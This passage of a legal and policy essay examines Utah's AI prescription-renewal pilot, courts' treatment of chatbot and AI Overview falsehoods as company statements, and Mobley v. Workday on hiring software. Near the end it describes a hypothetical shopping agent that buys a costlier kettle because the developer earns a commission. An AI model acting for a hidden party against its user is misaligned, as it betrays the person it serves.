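The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gave a fuller answer. The office accepted that a full medical record supports better decisions than a list of dispensed drugs, especially in chronic disease. But it noted that clinics often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most states can issue some refills from dispensing records alone. Delay also does harm, since estimates link about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines. The office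 therefore proposed that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records.

Comparing the AI with ordinary care instead of ideal care is fair. However, the office also relied on doctors reviewing every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, and that advance review ends with phase one. The office wrote that the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but in the same memo it proposed that patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list, have a blood test within 30 days of their first refill.

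The office also proposed extra screening for blood thinners and the removal of flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. By July, a drug for irregular heartbeats was off the list, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests from January through September, according to figures the radio station KUER published in October. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI over a safety concern, Nonalgorithmic reports. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's results for the state.

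### What 250 clean cases can show

If doctors review 250 renewals and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 120 errors in 10,000 renewals, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of 250 clean renewals in a row is (1 − 0.012)^250, or about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives roughly the same limit. If the 1,000 cases in phase two were also clean, the limit would fall to 0.24%, or 24 errors in 10,000. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean cases.

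The pilot recorded 13 safety disagreements among at most 2,317 reviewed requests, a rate of at least 0.56%. A disagreement does not necessarily mean that a patient was harmed. At a rate of 0.56%, about a quarter of 250-case runs would contain no such disagreements, making the system look perfect.

An overall rate also gives little information about individual drugs. If a drug accounts for one renewal in 200, there is a 29% chance that none of the 250 reviewed renewals involves it. Reviewing 250 renewals in each category would reduce this problem, so the difference between the press accounts and the agreement matters.

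A new doctor's first 250 refills would be no stronger as statistical evidence than the AI's. Supervisors can trust the doctor sooner because they have other evidence, including years of training and examinations. They also know that a doctor who understands why aspirin is risky with one blood thinner will usually be careful with another. A language model's good work on common drugs is weaker evidence that it will handle rare ones well, because models are more likely to get facts wrong when those facts seldom appear in their training text.

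### A record that belongs to one version

A trainee's record predicts later work because the same person does it, usually with more skill. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, includes regular updates and using clinical outcomes in further training. The agreement has no provision for restarting the doctors' review when the software changes. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, has warned that once a tool has been accepted, vendors may be able to change it significantly without the same scrutiny.

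Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where doctors found it too cautious. This is a reasonable response to the results, but the tuned system will approve some cases that the earlier version sent to a doctor. Mistakes are probably more likely in these borderline cases, and the earlier version's record of safe approvals doesn't include any of them.

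How much of the record still applies after an update depends on what changed. Removing a drug from the list doesn't affect the evidence about the other drugs, but replacing the underlying model weakens it, since a newer model can be less reliable in some respects, as OpenAI's Astra was. Doctronic has to log every decision, so it could run old cases through a new version and ask doctors to examine those where the answers differ. This would cost less than a new trial and focus on the changes. Rerunning old cases could not show how the new version questions a live patient, so the company would still need some new cases under full review.

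Copying makes an undetected flaw more serious. A doctor with a blind spot about one drug combination endangers their own patients, and a colleague with different training may notice, but every copy of an AI system has the same blind spot. If a flaw affects one renewal in 1,000, it has a 78% chance of not appearing in 250 reviewed renewals, and it would affect about 1,000 patients in a million renewals. But once somebody finds the flaw, the company can correct every copy at once. Removing a drug from the list takes effect immediately for all patients and doesn't depend on the model's memory.

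### Licensing the software or the company

Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues proposed in 2025 that states license clinical AI much as they license practitioners. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Bressman does not oppose AI prescribing but thinks it should meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who must first complete years of training and testing. He thinks Utah has already given a medical licence to something that is not human, whatever the state calls it.

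The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, outlines one option for a real licence. It would combine training evaluated by the federal Food and Drug Administration, a "digital residency" monitored by the state, and continuing enforcement by the licensing division. A licence is attractive because existing law has no category for software that behaves like a supervised practitioner, a gap noted in other State of Utah slides. It could also limit the software to particular tasks, as the drug list does now.

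A licence certifies that a human professional is competent and gives them something to lose. Software can pass an examination, but the result may not hold for the next version, and the software cannot fear losing its licence.

Several bills would avoid that second problem by licensing a company. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft model law from an American association of state legislators, would recognise the AI service provider as a new type of healthcare provider. A bill before the Iowa Legislature would license a corporation or other legal entity to operate clinical AI services. Supporters see this as an extension of supervised practice. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) compares it with the path that nurse practitioners and physician assistants took into American medicine. A company is a better licence holder than a program because it has money and can change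 the software. But the comparison with nurse practitioners shares the trainee model's weakness, since a nurse who has earned more independence is the same person the following year, while the software may have changed.

Medical bodies have a more basic objection. The American College of Physicians is concerned by any proposal to let an AI system approve prescription renewals without a doctor who reviews them and is accountable at the time, regardless of who holds the licence.

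### Insurance and a revocable permit

The state cannot discipline the software, so the scheme relies on pressure on Doctronic. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and Doctronic would then lose its protection from the licensing law. It would probably also lose its best argument for entering other states, and it has already talked to regulators in Arizona. This is a serious threat to the executives who decide how cautious the system should be. But it also gives them a reason to interpret doubtful incidents in the company's favor, and most of the state's information comes from the company's reports. The independent check by clinicians is therefore an important part of the deterrent.

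Insurance makes it more likely that an injured patient gets paid. An insurer can also raise premiums or demand safeguards after a run of claims. But because the insurer covers part of the cost of mistakes, the company has less reason to prevent them. Premiums are also hard to set because there have been few claims to learn from. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello says courts have not worked out who is liable for such errors, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

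Neither arrangement deters much if patients cannot bring claims. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. At $4 a renewal, the cap would be $200 for almost everyone. The office proposed deleting the denial and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. A *JAMA Internal Medicine* article published on August 31 still described terms that capped damages and required individual arbitration, according to Nonalgorithmic.

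Utah has also approved similar schemes. Another company, Legion Health, may renew some psychiatric medicines, again with special review of the first 250 requests. The Utah Department of Commerce says the agreement leaves patients' legal remedies intact. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) also lists pilots by Nolla and August AI. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the newer projects include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth.

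On November 24 the state published a draft law for clinical AI, summarised in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). A clinician's review would count as meaningful only if the clinician evaluated the specific output for the specific patient before it reached the patient, and had the power to reject it. Checking only a sample or checking afterwards would not count. By that definition, the second and third phases of the Doctronic pilot involve no meaningful review.

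The draft would still permit such systems, but only under a temporary agreement with the state, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability. If a system acts before a clinician's review, a patient could sue anyone who controls it for malpractice as a health care provider, and could recover the full amount from any one of them. The developer would count as a controller, as would anyone else, possibly including a hospital, with the authority or practical ability to configure or disable the system.

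## Company chatbots as employees or as the company's own words

Utah's draft law would let an injured patient sue anyone who controls a clinical AI system. There is seldom a similar statute for cases where an ordinary company's chatbot misleads a customer, so a court has to use an older rule to hold the company liable. The court can compare the chatbot to an employee, whose wrongs the employer pays for, or treat whatever the chatbot writes as the company's own statement. Companies tend to lose either way, but the employee comparison has gaps that a company could use as a defence.

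### Air Canada's refund rule

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's actual policy, on a page linked in the answer, ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

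Moffatt took the dispute to a small-claims body in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, and counted the chatbot among them. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he found remarkable. (The phrase is Rivers's summary of the argument, although Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, quotes it as the airline's own.)

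The airline's comparison did not help its case. Employers are ordinarily liable for what their staff tell customers, so Air Canada would have been liable even if the chatbot had counted as staff. Rivers instead held that the chatbot was simply part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation. That requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Rivers located the negligence in the company, which had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site, since Air Canada did not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. He awarded C$650.88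 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. (Two ten-dollar slips in the sums cost Moffatt C$20. On the decision's own figures, the loss was C$670.88.)

The case is weak authority despite its fame. In a message to other private-law scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada did not file the contract terms it relied on. It also gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so a language model may have made up the refund rule, or somebody may have typed it into a script. Rivers did not describe what a careful airline would have done.

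### Two regulators and the employee comparison

Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), adopted the employee comparison on March 9, 2026. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

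Like the trainee comparison in *Ayinde*, the CMA's employee comparison concerns the people who must answer for the software. Consumer law already places its duties on the business, so the CMA does not need the program to be an employee in any legal sense. Its practical advice would also be odd if applied to staff. The CMA uses "training" an AI agent to mean giving it the right data and prompts and testing it before launch. If the agent keeps overlooking the company's extended returns policy, the CMA says the business should quickly rewrite the prompts or change the workflow. It also says someone with suitable experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers.

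The Dutch privacy and consumer regulators, which published draft guidance on November 30, 2026, are worried that customers will mistake a chatbot for an employee. Robinson (2026) reports in *Dutch regulators draft chatbot guidance* that they think a human name, or even the label "virtual assistant", can cause confusion. Under the draft, companies and public bodies should make clear from the start that the customer is talking to a chatbot. Everyone should be able to use the chatbot, it should give correct information, and staff should be available when it cannot help. The organisation should also test it regularly for errors, data leaks and discrimination.

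The draft warns businesses that wrong or misleading chatbot answers can be an unfair commercial practice. It does not cover general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, or chatbots that decide matters such as loans and benefits, which fall under stricter rules. It is not law, and the regulators are taking comments until January 11, 2027.

### Google's summaries as Google's statements

German judges have explained more fully than Rivers did why a company should answer for AI output. In January 2026, a Google search for a Munich publisher's name plus the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview, the generated summary shown above ordinary search results. Google's autocomplete suggests that search to anyone who types the publisher's name. The summary began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It confused the publisher with other companies, and one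 of its listed sources, a law firm's warning, was unrelated to the publisher.

The publisher and a subsidiary complained on February 2, first by letter and email and then through Google's online form. The same search still produced a similar text on February 10. In a judgment dated May 28, the regional court LG München I (2026) issued an interim injunction covering most of the disputed statements.

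German law usually protects search engines from liability for the pages they link to until somebody notifies them of an obvious violation. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the Munich judges denied Google that protection because its AI overview composed an answer instead of listing results. The overview had its own wording and structure, and it made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Google could also check an overview against the sources without contacting anybody, but it cannot readily check whether the claims on someone else's website are true.

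The judges also worried that the publisher might have no one else to sue, because the owners of the linked websites had never made the false claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, there might be no one to hold liable for a fabrication that took some work to disprove. This is probably the best argument in the judgment, and it applies particularly to confident fabrication.

Google's lawyers argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges replied that the audience's ability to discover the truth does not normally excuse a speaker. They compared users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. The overview was complete and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, and it would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Google has repeated that "people can dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark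 German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026) reports that Google said it would appeal.

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) took nearly the opposite view in a trademark case. A perfume company objected to a search operator's AI summaries that listed cheap imitations of its scents. The Berlin judges thought that a reasonably attentive user would see the summaries as a new format for search results, and that the operator did not steer their content.

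Some of this disagreement comes from trademark law, where the test is whether a company used the brand in its own commercial communication. The perfume summaries also seem to have accurately reported what sellers' websites said. But the courts also disagree about whether an operator controls its AI, which matters well beyond trademarks. I think the Munich court has the stronger argument on the facts of these systems, because the operator can change or switch off whatever produces the sentences, even though it does not choose each one.

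Vetrugno sees the German rulings converging on liability. The Berlin decision does not fit that pattern, but a decision by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm does. In that case, a beauty clinic's chatbot described the clinic's two directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, although neither had completed specialist training. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, and that an outside firm had built it using only accurate text from the clinic's website. The judges held that the chatbot was a technical means by which the clinic talked to patients. Because the clinic had easily had the chatbot reprogrammed after a complaint, they inferred that the clinic controlled it. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) cites the decision and *Moffatt* together as a sign that judges will treat chatbot answers like any other website text. The Hamm decision is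 not final, since the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

### A reader who knew better

OpenAI's warnings to users helped it win *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in Georgia on May 19, 2025. Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. The summary falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Goldman recounts in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl had seen the warnings about false output and knew that his version of ChatGPT had a cutoff date before the lawsuit. Within 90 minutes he knew that the accusation was invented.

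Walters sued for defamation and lost without a trial. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), the judge asked how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the output. She concluded that such a reader could not have taken it as fact, which meant that it was not defamatory. She also found no negligence and no actual malice, ABA Journal reports. (Actual malice means knowing that a statement is false, or recklessly ignoring the possibility.)

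OpenAI won in large part because Riehl sat on the foundation's board and was unusually well placed to spot the mistake. The case would have been harder for OpenAI if a stranger had believed the summary and passed it on to Walters's employer. The Munich judges considered ordinary users and an overview that carried no warning. Both decisions could therefore be right on their facts, although the Munich judges plainly gave less weight to the public's general knowledge that AI makes mistakes.

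### Why a chatbot makes a poor employee

Vicarious liability depends on a wrong by the employee. A chatbot that invents a refund rule is inaccurate, but unlike a careless clerk, it owes nobody a duty of care and so cannot breach one. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes non-binding statements of English law, starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality and cannot itself be liable. A court that accepted this premise and applied vicarious liability literally would find no employee's wrong to attribute to the company. Schneier points out that companies would have an extra reason to replace people with AI if doing so also removed their liability.

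Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, defends the comparison by likening AI to a "judgment-proof" agent, one who cannot pay damages. Lior argues that the human principal should pay, because only the principal responds to incentives and can take precautions or buy insurance. That is a good reason to hold companies liable. But a penniless employee can still be careless, and the employer pays because of that carelessness. If the law does not require carelessness when the agent is an AI, the company becomes strictly liable, which is the outcome Lior wants. The case for strict liability then rests on incentives and insurance, and the comparison with employees adds little.

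A court could instead ask whether a human employee who gave the same answer would have been careless. This test would work well for Air Canada's refund rule, but it would be harsh in general. People rarely make things up by accident, so nearly every chatbot fabrication would count as careless, however much work the company had put into preventing it.

The second condition is that the employee was acting in the course of the job. Courts can ask whether a human employee was doing the employer's work or pursuing a private purpose, but a chatbot has no private purposes and is never off duty. Suppose that a passenger asks an airline's chatbot whether a sleeping pill is safe with heart medicine, and the chatbot makes up an answer. If everything a chatbot writes is in the course of its job, the condition excludes nothing. If only authorised answers count, the company is not liable for made-up answers,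 which are the most likely to do harm.

The comparison with employees also works poorly for training and discipline. After the complaint in the Hamm case, the clinic instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter to keep that word out of its answers. This stopped the false claims. But the clinic's website had also advertised doctors who were specialists, and the chatbot could presumably no longer mention their titles. A receptionist would only have needed to be told which doctors were specialists.

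Google's overview had also changed by the time of the Munich hearing, and now included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The judges still granted the injunction, partly because nobody could rule out that the algorithms would repeat the old claims. Each violation is punishable by a fine of up to €250,000 or detention of Google's managers. These penalties are aimed at a company and people who have something to lose, and the court could impose them without treating the software as an employee.

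### What changes when the words are the company's

If a chatbot's answer is the company's own statement, a court does not need to find a careless employee. It asks whether the statement was false and whether the company met its own duties. The sleeping-pill example also becomes easier, because the airline made the statement and the court can decide whether a passenger could reasonably rely on an airline for medical advice. Courts already answer similar questions about leaflets and websites. It also does not matter that a legal agent has to be a person, because this approach does not treat the program as an agent.

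Calling the output the company's words is still something of a fiction, since nobody at Google believed that the publisher ran scams. The Munich judges acknowledged this when they weighed Google's freedom of expression. They gave that freedom less weight because the overview came from an algorithm and expressed no person's conviction, and they saw the overview mainly as part of Google's business. Google is therefore liable as a speaker but has less than a speaker's usual protection. That combination is defensible, because a company can be responsible for a text without anyone holding the opinion in it, but the judgment does not discuss the tension at length.

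The fiction that an assistant's words are the company's own causes more trouble where liability depends on what the speaker knew. In an American defamation case that requires actual malice, the claimant must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, but usually no one at the company has seen the statement before the user does. A company might know that its assistant often invents accusations and release it anyway, which looks more like recklessness. The fiction does not settle whether that general knowledge is enough.

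### How much care is enough

The Munich injunction did not require fault, but claims for damages in German law generally do, and negligent misrepresentation always requires it. So courts will have to decide how much checking a careful company does. The Munich judges considered whether Google's duty to check began only when somebody complained, but they did not need to decide, because the publisher had complained and Google had not checked.

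The Hamm judges were more demanding. They thought a careful clinic would have expected patients to ask about its doctors' qualifications and made sure before launch that the chatbot answered correctly. They left open whether the same applies when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

This is a sensible standard for predictable questions, which take little work to test. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is about bereavement fares and the chatbot gets half of these wrong. A reviewer who reads 200 random conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing the mistake. A tester who asks the chatbot about these fares five times has a 97% chance, if the answers vary independently, compared with 50% for asking once. The regular reviews that the CMA recommends are more useful for finding questions that nobody predicted.

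A search engine's operator cannot predict users' questions in this way. Schneier cites tests in which AI Overviews were wrong about 10% of the time and calculates that Google produces 16,000 faulty summaries a second. That figure is too high, because it assumes that every search triggers an overview, but even a small fraction of it would overwhelm human reviewers. Google would need software that compares each overview with its sources, a kind of control the Munich judges suggested. Such software will miss some errors, and no court has yet said how many are acceptable.

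### Disclaimers

A warning can defeat a customer's claim by making it unreasonable to rely on the answer. Moffatt's case would have been weaker if Air Canada's chatbot had displayed a prominent notice that its answers might be wrong. But a company that installs a chatbot to answer customers' questions invites them to rely on it. The Hamm judges made this point when the clinic argued that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, writing that the clinic would hardly have chosen to use a chatbot if patients really distrusted its answers. Similarly, a sign at the check-in desk warning that clerks sometimes make up refund rules would do little to protect an airline.

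People whom a chatbot defames, by contrast, never see the warning and have agreed to nothing. A disclaimer can affect their claim only by changing how readers understand the words, as it did in *Walters*. That protection is easily lost, because a reader can copy the accusation and leave out the warning. A disclaimer also costs the company little and does not make the output more accurate, so courts have reason to give general disclaimers limited weight.

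### Recovering the money from the developer

Many deployers buy their chatbots from a supplier. Under the CMA's guidance and the Hamm decision, the deployer is still responsible to the customer, so the customer does not have to work out whether the model, the prompt or the company's data caused the error. The deployer then has to decide whether to pursue a claim against its supplier.

The contract between them will often settle this, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*. Without a contract, negligence is likely to be the main route to a claim, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that the Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement reached two conclusions: businesses cannot avoid responsibility just because a chatbot produced the false information, and developers of general-purpose models will not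 usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier ones on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

Whether the error was "unforeseeable" depends on how specifically it is described. No developer could have predicted that a chatbot would call Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick specialists, but developers know that language models invent facts about people. Under English negligence law, generally only the kind of harm must be foreseeable, not its exact details, which helps the deployer. The developer can answer that it warned the deployer about fabrication, and that the deployer chose the task and could have tested the obvious questions. In a dispute the size of Moffatt's, the legal costs would be many times the refund, so a small business will usually bear the loss itself unless its contract provides otherwise.

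## Hiring software as the employer's agent in Mobley v. Workday

Customers misled by a chatbot usually sue the company that deployed it, which may then recover little from its supplier. Derek Mobley, an American job applicant, instead sued the supplier, Workday, which sells hiring software. He argued that Workday was the legal agent of the employers that had rejected him. In 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco let the case go ahead on that theory. Her ruling was about Workday as a company, though it is easily misread as deciding that software can be a legal agent, which American agency law does not allow.

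### Control, consent and authority

Agency requires control by the principal, so paying for someone's work is not enough to make them a legal agent. DeMott gives the example of *Batzel v. Smith* in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*. A company paid $8,000 to sponsor a website, whose operator published an email accusing a woman of owning looted paintings. She sued both him and the sponsor. The sponsor was not liable for his actions, because the sponsorship agreement gave it no right to control what he published.

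A legal agent can bind its principal if it has actual or apparent authority. It has actual authority when it reasonably believes, based on the principal's words and conduct, that the principal wants it to take the action. It has apparent authority when the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent is authorized.

Two of DeMott's cases show when apparent authority exists. In one, a seller of old railcars dealt with a man whose email address carried another company's domain name. The buyer's check for about $115,000 bounced, and the seller tried to collect from that company but failed, because an email address reveals too little about what its holder may agree to. In the other, from 1917, Thomas Edison's record company sent a man to hire singers for recitals. The company had told him to promise payment only out of each recital's revenue, but he offered the usual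 unconditional terms. The singers could not have known about the restriction, so his offer bound the company.

A legal agent also owes duties to its principal. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper written for a 2026 machine learning conference, lists loyalty, obedience, care and candour. Loyalty means acting only for the principal, taking no secret commissions, and not serving a second principal unless everyone consents. Obedience means following the principal's instructions. Care means acting with the skill that comparable agents normally show, and candour means keeping the principal informed of relevant facts.

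### Programs as instruments

Only a person can be a legal agent, although "person" includes companies and governments. This requirement has little to do with intelligence, since, as DeMott explains, a child with enough ability for the task can make a binding contract on an adult's behalf. A program can't be an agent because it can't hold legal rights or owe obligations, so the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats it as an instrument of the person using it, like a typewriter or a fax machine.

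If the program malfunctions unexpectedly, the user is in the same position as the owner of any other faulty machine. The user also cannot argue that the program was on a "frolic", the defence available to an employer whose employee does harm while pursuing private ends. This avoids having to decide what counts as the course of a chatbot's job.

American law on electronic contracts uses the word "agent" for software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts or responds without an individual's review. Two such programs can form a binding contract between the people or companies using them, even if no human looks at it. Neither this act nor the equivalent federal statute counts an electronic agent as a person, and the official commentary to the uniform act calls it a machine and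 a tool of whoever uses it.

These rules work well for a program that reorders printer paper when stock runs low, but they are harder to apply to an AI agent that must decide what "find me a good hotel" permits. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to look at the user's commands, settings and permission toggles, and at whether the user objected to similar actions in the past. Courts may also treat a user who knowingly keeps the benefit of an unauthorised purchase as having approved it.

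### A hundred rejections

Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says that from 2017 on he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. One of the jobs, at Hewlett Packard, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He sent another application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., which suggests that no human had read it.

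Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 under the federal laws against race, age and disability discrimination at work. These laws apply to employers and employment agencies. Workday replied that it was only a software vendor, and so neither of these.

In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (July 12, 2024), Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, since Mobley had found the jobs himself. But the laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Other federal courts had held that a company becomes such an agent when an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform. Lin found that rejecting applicants is one of those functions, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had delegated it to Workday.

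Lin was worried about a gap in the law. At the hearing, she asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers using the tool do not know this, so they have not intentionally discriminated. If the law does not cover the vendor, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination.

The judge also saw no reason to treat software differently from human screeners. In an earlier case, a benefits administrator had used life-expectancy tables that led to higher payments for men, and an appeals court held the administrator liable as the employer's agent without asking how it did the calculations. Under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

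Most software vendors would still not be agents under the ruling. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet, drops everyone over forty and emails the rejections, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider has taken part in the decision. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools did take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate. The main surviving claims were for disparate impact, which means that a practice harms a protected group more than others, regardless of intent. At this stage she had to assume that his factual allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the tools discriminated.

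### The company is the legal agent

The legal agent in the ruling is Workday, a company with assets and lawyers, which uses its software to do the delegated work. Some of the order's wording blurs this distinction. Lin compares delegation to "an automated agent" with delegation to a human one, although she concludes that Workday is its customers' agent. Frankfurt Kurnit also blurs the distinction when it summarises her as reasoning that the AI tools could function as the employer's agent.

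Applicants would gain nothing from treating the scoring program as the legal agent, because the program, unlike Workday, cannot pay damages. None of the three traits that cause problems for other comparisons is much of an obstacle to treating a vendor as the employer's agent.

The ruling may not carry over to other areas of law. The general law of agency defines an agent partly by the principal's right of control. Lin asked instead whether the employer had delegated one of its traditional functions, and she counted the customers' lack of tight control over Workday as a reason to hold Workday separately liable. The two approaches can be reconciled, because a principal can have the right to control an agent without constantly exercising it. Still, her test comes from discrimination cases, and a court deciding whether an AI agent's purchase binds its user would have little reason to adopt it.

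### From one applicant to 15,000

On May 16, 2025, Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over and invite them to join the age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) limits the group to people who have applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020, and were "denied employment recommendations". Applicants meet that description if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and the employer either received the result or never saw the application because Workday had rejected it automatically.

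Workday objected that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected through its software in the period, so the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that widespread discrimination, if proved, would not justify leaving its victims uninformed. She also repeated the spreadsheet comparison, excluding from the group any applicant whom Workday's software screened using only the employer's own criteria.

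Workday also denied that it recommends anyone. Its Candidate Skills Match feature compares an application with the job posting and rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought that a "low" rating could count as a refusal to recommend the applicant, even if a human made the final decision. This seems right in principle, because a recruiter who has 800 applications and opens only the "strong" ones is letting the software reject the rest, whatever the contract says about who decides.

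The order was only a first step, decided under a low standard of proof. The federal agency that enforces these laws had supported Mobley on the earlier motion, citing guidance on AI and hiring that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

Workday lost several more rulings in 2026. In March, Lin held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination law, HR Dive reports. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately. In June she allowed claims under California law because Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. She also let a disability claim proceed on the theory that the software detects signs of illness, such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI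 Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday says that the claims are false, that its tools consider only qualifications, and that customers keep full control of hiring.

The plaintiffs have also had setbacks. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page, Lin said in January that evidence indicated their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". In June the court ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data. The plaintiffs may therefore be unable to see the best evidence of whether the tools disadvantage older applicants.

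On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the wider class actions that the plaintiffs want over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so the court would have to judge agency job by job. Workday also says that for most of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday had to hand over does not record it.

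Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because few applicants would notice the effect of a biased tool. If the tool halved an applicant's chance of an interview from 10% to 5%, the number of applications ending in rejection or silence would rise only from 90 to 95 out of 100. Only statistics on many applicants could show the difference, and so far the plaintiffs do not seem to have them for age. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

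### Whose instructions a shopping agent follows

Workday's scoring features are not AI assistants, and the case does not depend on whether a program could perform a legal agent's duties. But many people will expect an AI agent that books their travel or does their shopping to perform those duties. It is more doubtful that a program could perform the duty of loyalty than the other three.

A human legal agent normally has one principal, but an AI agent follows instructions from the developer, the deployer and the user, and the user sees only their own instructions. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a developer that sets a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue with the developer.

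Suppose a user asks such an agent to buy a particular kettle at the lowest price. One shop sells it for $42, and another sells it for $49 and pays the developer an 8% commission. The agent buys the $49 kettle, so the user loses $7 and the developer gains $3.92. A human buyer who did this would have taken a secret commission, which is a plain breach of loyalty, but the model receives nothing and has no interest of its own in the sale. The user's complaint is against the developer, and its success may depend on whether the developer is the user's legal agent.

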